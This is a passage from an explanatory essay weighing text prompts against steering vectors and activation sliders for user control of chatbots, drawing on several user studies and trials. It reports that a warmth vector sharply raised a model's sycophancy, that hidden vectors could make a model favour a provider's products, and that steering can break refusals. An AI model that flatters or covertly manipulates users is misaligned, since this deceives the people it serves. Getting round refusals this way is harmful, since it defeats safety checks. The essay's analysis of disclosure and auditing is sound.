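All 16 users wanted to adjust the qualities that the sliders offered, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Anyone who sees a slider called "Formality" can type "make it more formal", so these users needed the idea more than they needed access to activations. A chat model can also suggest ideas. Eight other people compared the slider names with names proposed by a chat model, and judged 81% of the slider names and 84% of the chat model's names useful. The slider names were more often both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%). This test was small and compared only the names, not working sliders.

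In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues tested steering for personal preferences, such as for cheap or expensive gifts. Fourteen people first rated their own preferences, then used four chatbots based on Gemma-2-9B. One took only text. The other three used steering, with the strength set by a slider, by the user's choices between pairs of sample answers, or automatically from the user's reactions. The researchers measured how closely the chatbots' suggestions followed the stated preferences, and which chatbot each person was most likely to use again.

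| Chatbot | Correlation with stated preferences | People who rated it highest for future use |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.11 | 0 |
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Choices between samples | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learned from reactions | 0.26 | 5 |

Only the correlations for the slider and the sample choices were statistically significant. None of the steered chatbots scored significantly higher than the text-only one for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of future use. All 14 participants chose a steered chatbot as their favourite, but three of the four chatbots were steered, so random choices would have produced 10 or 11 such favourites on average. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the text-only chatbot was a relatively weak comparison because it didn't help users express their preferences.

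### How the means compare for a user

| | Text prompt | Soft prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read it? | Yes, unless a search produced gibberish | No | No |
| Who can check what it does? | Anyone who can use the model | People with the weights, or with a server that accepts vectors | People with the weights, or with a steering service |
| Does it work in another model? | Often, though the effect may change | Not directly | Not directly |
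| Can users set the degree? | Roughly, through wording | Not easily | Yes, through the strength |
| Can users combine several? | Yes, though instructions can conflict | Yes, with text | Yes, by adding vectors |
| How do users undo it? | Delete the text | Remove the vectors | Set the strength to zero |

Steering vectors have the clearest advantage over prompts when users want to adjust how strongly a model shows a behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B warmer and more eager to form a relationship with the user. Raising the vector's strength by one unit increased a judge's rating of this behaviour by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. Equivalent steps in written instructions increased the rating by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78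 for GPT-4o. Part of the difference could come from the models, because the researchers steered one model and prompted two others.

It is easy to combine vectors but hard to do it well. *DimSteer* adds together the directions of all active sliders, but its users weren't convinced that each slider changed only what its label described. Bo and colleagues steered one preference at a time because too much steering can make a model unstable.

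Undoing any of the three affects only what the model writes next. Earlier replies stay in the conversation unless the user deletes them, and the model may continue in the same style.

A user who changes provider can take a text prompt along more easily than a vector. A vector uploaded to Neuronpedia is specific to one model and one layer, and the same numbers would generally represent something else in another model.

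### Steering that users don't know about

A provider can also steer a model without telling its users. Trials by Kirk and colleagues give an idea of how much this could matter. In these trials, 2,028 British adults talked with the steered Llama model every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talked with it once. The researchers randomly assigned each person a steering strength between −1 (cold and formal) and +1 (very warm). Participants had consented to the research and were told its aims at the end.

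After four weeks, people who used a warmer model rated it 14.5 points higher on a 100-point scale from tool to friend than people who used a colder one. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

Users may not be able to change a steered model's behaviour by asking. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who told the model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. When the model was steered at a strength of 1.5 in either direction, these requests shifted its behaviour by less than 0.25 points out of 10, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models given written instructions instead of steering. That strength was higher than any used in the trials, and the requests weren't optimised to defeat the vector. Requests can override weaker steering. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study ended up by mistake with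 a chatbot steered towards cheap gifts, and corrected it by repeatedly asking for more luxurious ones.

Telling users what a vector is for may not tell them everything it does. Khashabi and colleagues showed with misleading soft prompts that the words nearest to a vector can leave out most of what it does. A vector whose nearest word is "polite" could also make the model favour the provider's products. A steering vector in a middle layer may have no meaningful nearest word.

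The provider may not have intended the effect that is hidden from users. As Kirk and colleagues raised the strength of their warmth vector from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. A notice that the provider had made its assistant "warmer" would be true, but users wouldn't learn from it that the assistant had also become more likely to flatter them.

A useful disclosure would therefore state the vector's purpose and its measured effects, including side effects. It would also state the steering strength and which users are steered, and show replies with and without steering, as Neuronpedia does. Publishing the vector's numbers would let outsiders check these statements for an open model. Outsiders can't use the numbers without access to the model, so an independent auditor would have to test a closed one.

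Providers can also change a model's behaviour through training without announcing it, and Goedecke believes Anthropic uses training instead of steering when it wants a particular behaviour. Steering makes it easier to treat users differently, because a provider can change the steering strength for one user or one conversation without retraining the model.

### Should users get activation controls?

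The best argument for opening these controls is that users otherwise depend on the provider to change anything that prompts can't override. If a company can make its assistant warmer in a way that prompts can't reverse, a slider would let users turn the warmth down. Sliders also allow finer adjustments than wording does, and users don't have to put every preference into words. The damage that Auto Steer caused is avoidable. At strengths between −1 and +1, Kirk and colleagues' model stayed within 2–5% of its normal score on most of 12 benchmarks. A provider could offer only vectors it has tested, within a safe range. Goodfire similarly removed features linked to harmful content before launching its service, and it also filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs.

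The best argument for keeping to text is that users, providers and auditors can all read it. A filter can search a prompt for a harmful request, but nobody can reliably read an uploaded vector, and vectors can break refusals that withstand a text attack. Steering would also expose users to side effects that the labels don't mention, and its benefits are still uncertain, since the steered chatbots didn't significantly improve users' satisfaction or sense of control. An interface can offer sliders without steering. Mallavarapu and Gu describe an earlier system, Malleable Prompting, that turns users' written preferences into sliders and other controls.

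The objections are much stronger against uploaded vectors than against a short menu of tested ones. For hosted models, the menu seems the better choice, with text for everything it doesn't cover. But the menu may not have to work through activations. Neither user study compared steering sliders with identical-looking sliders that rewrite the prompt, so the savings in time and effort may come from the sliders rather than the steering.
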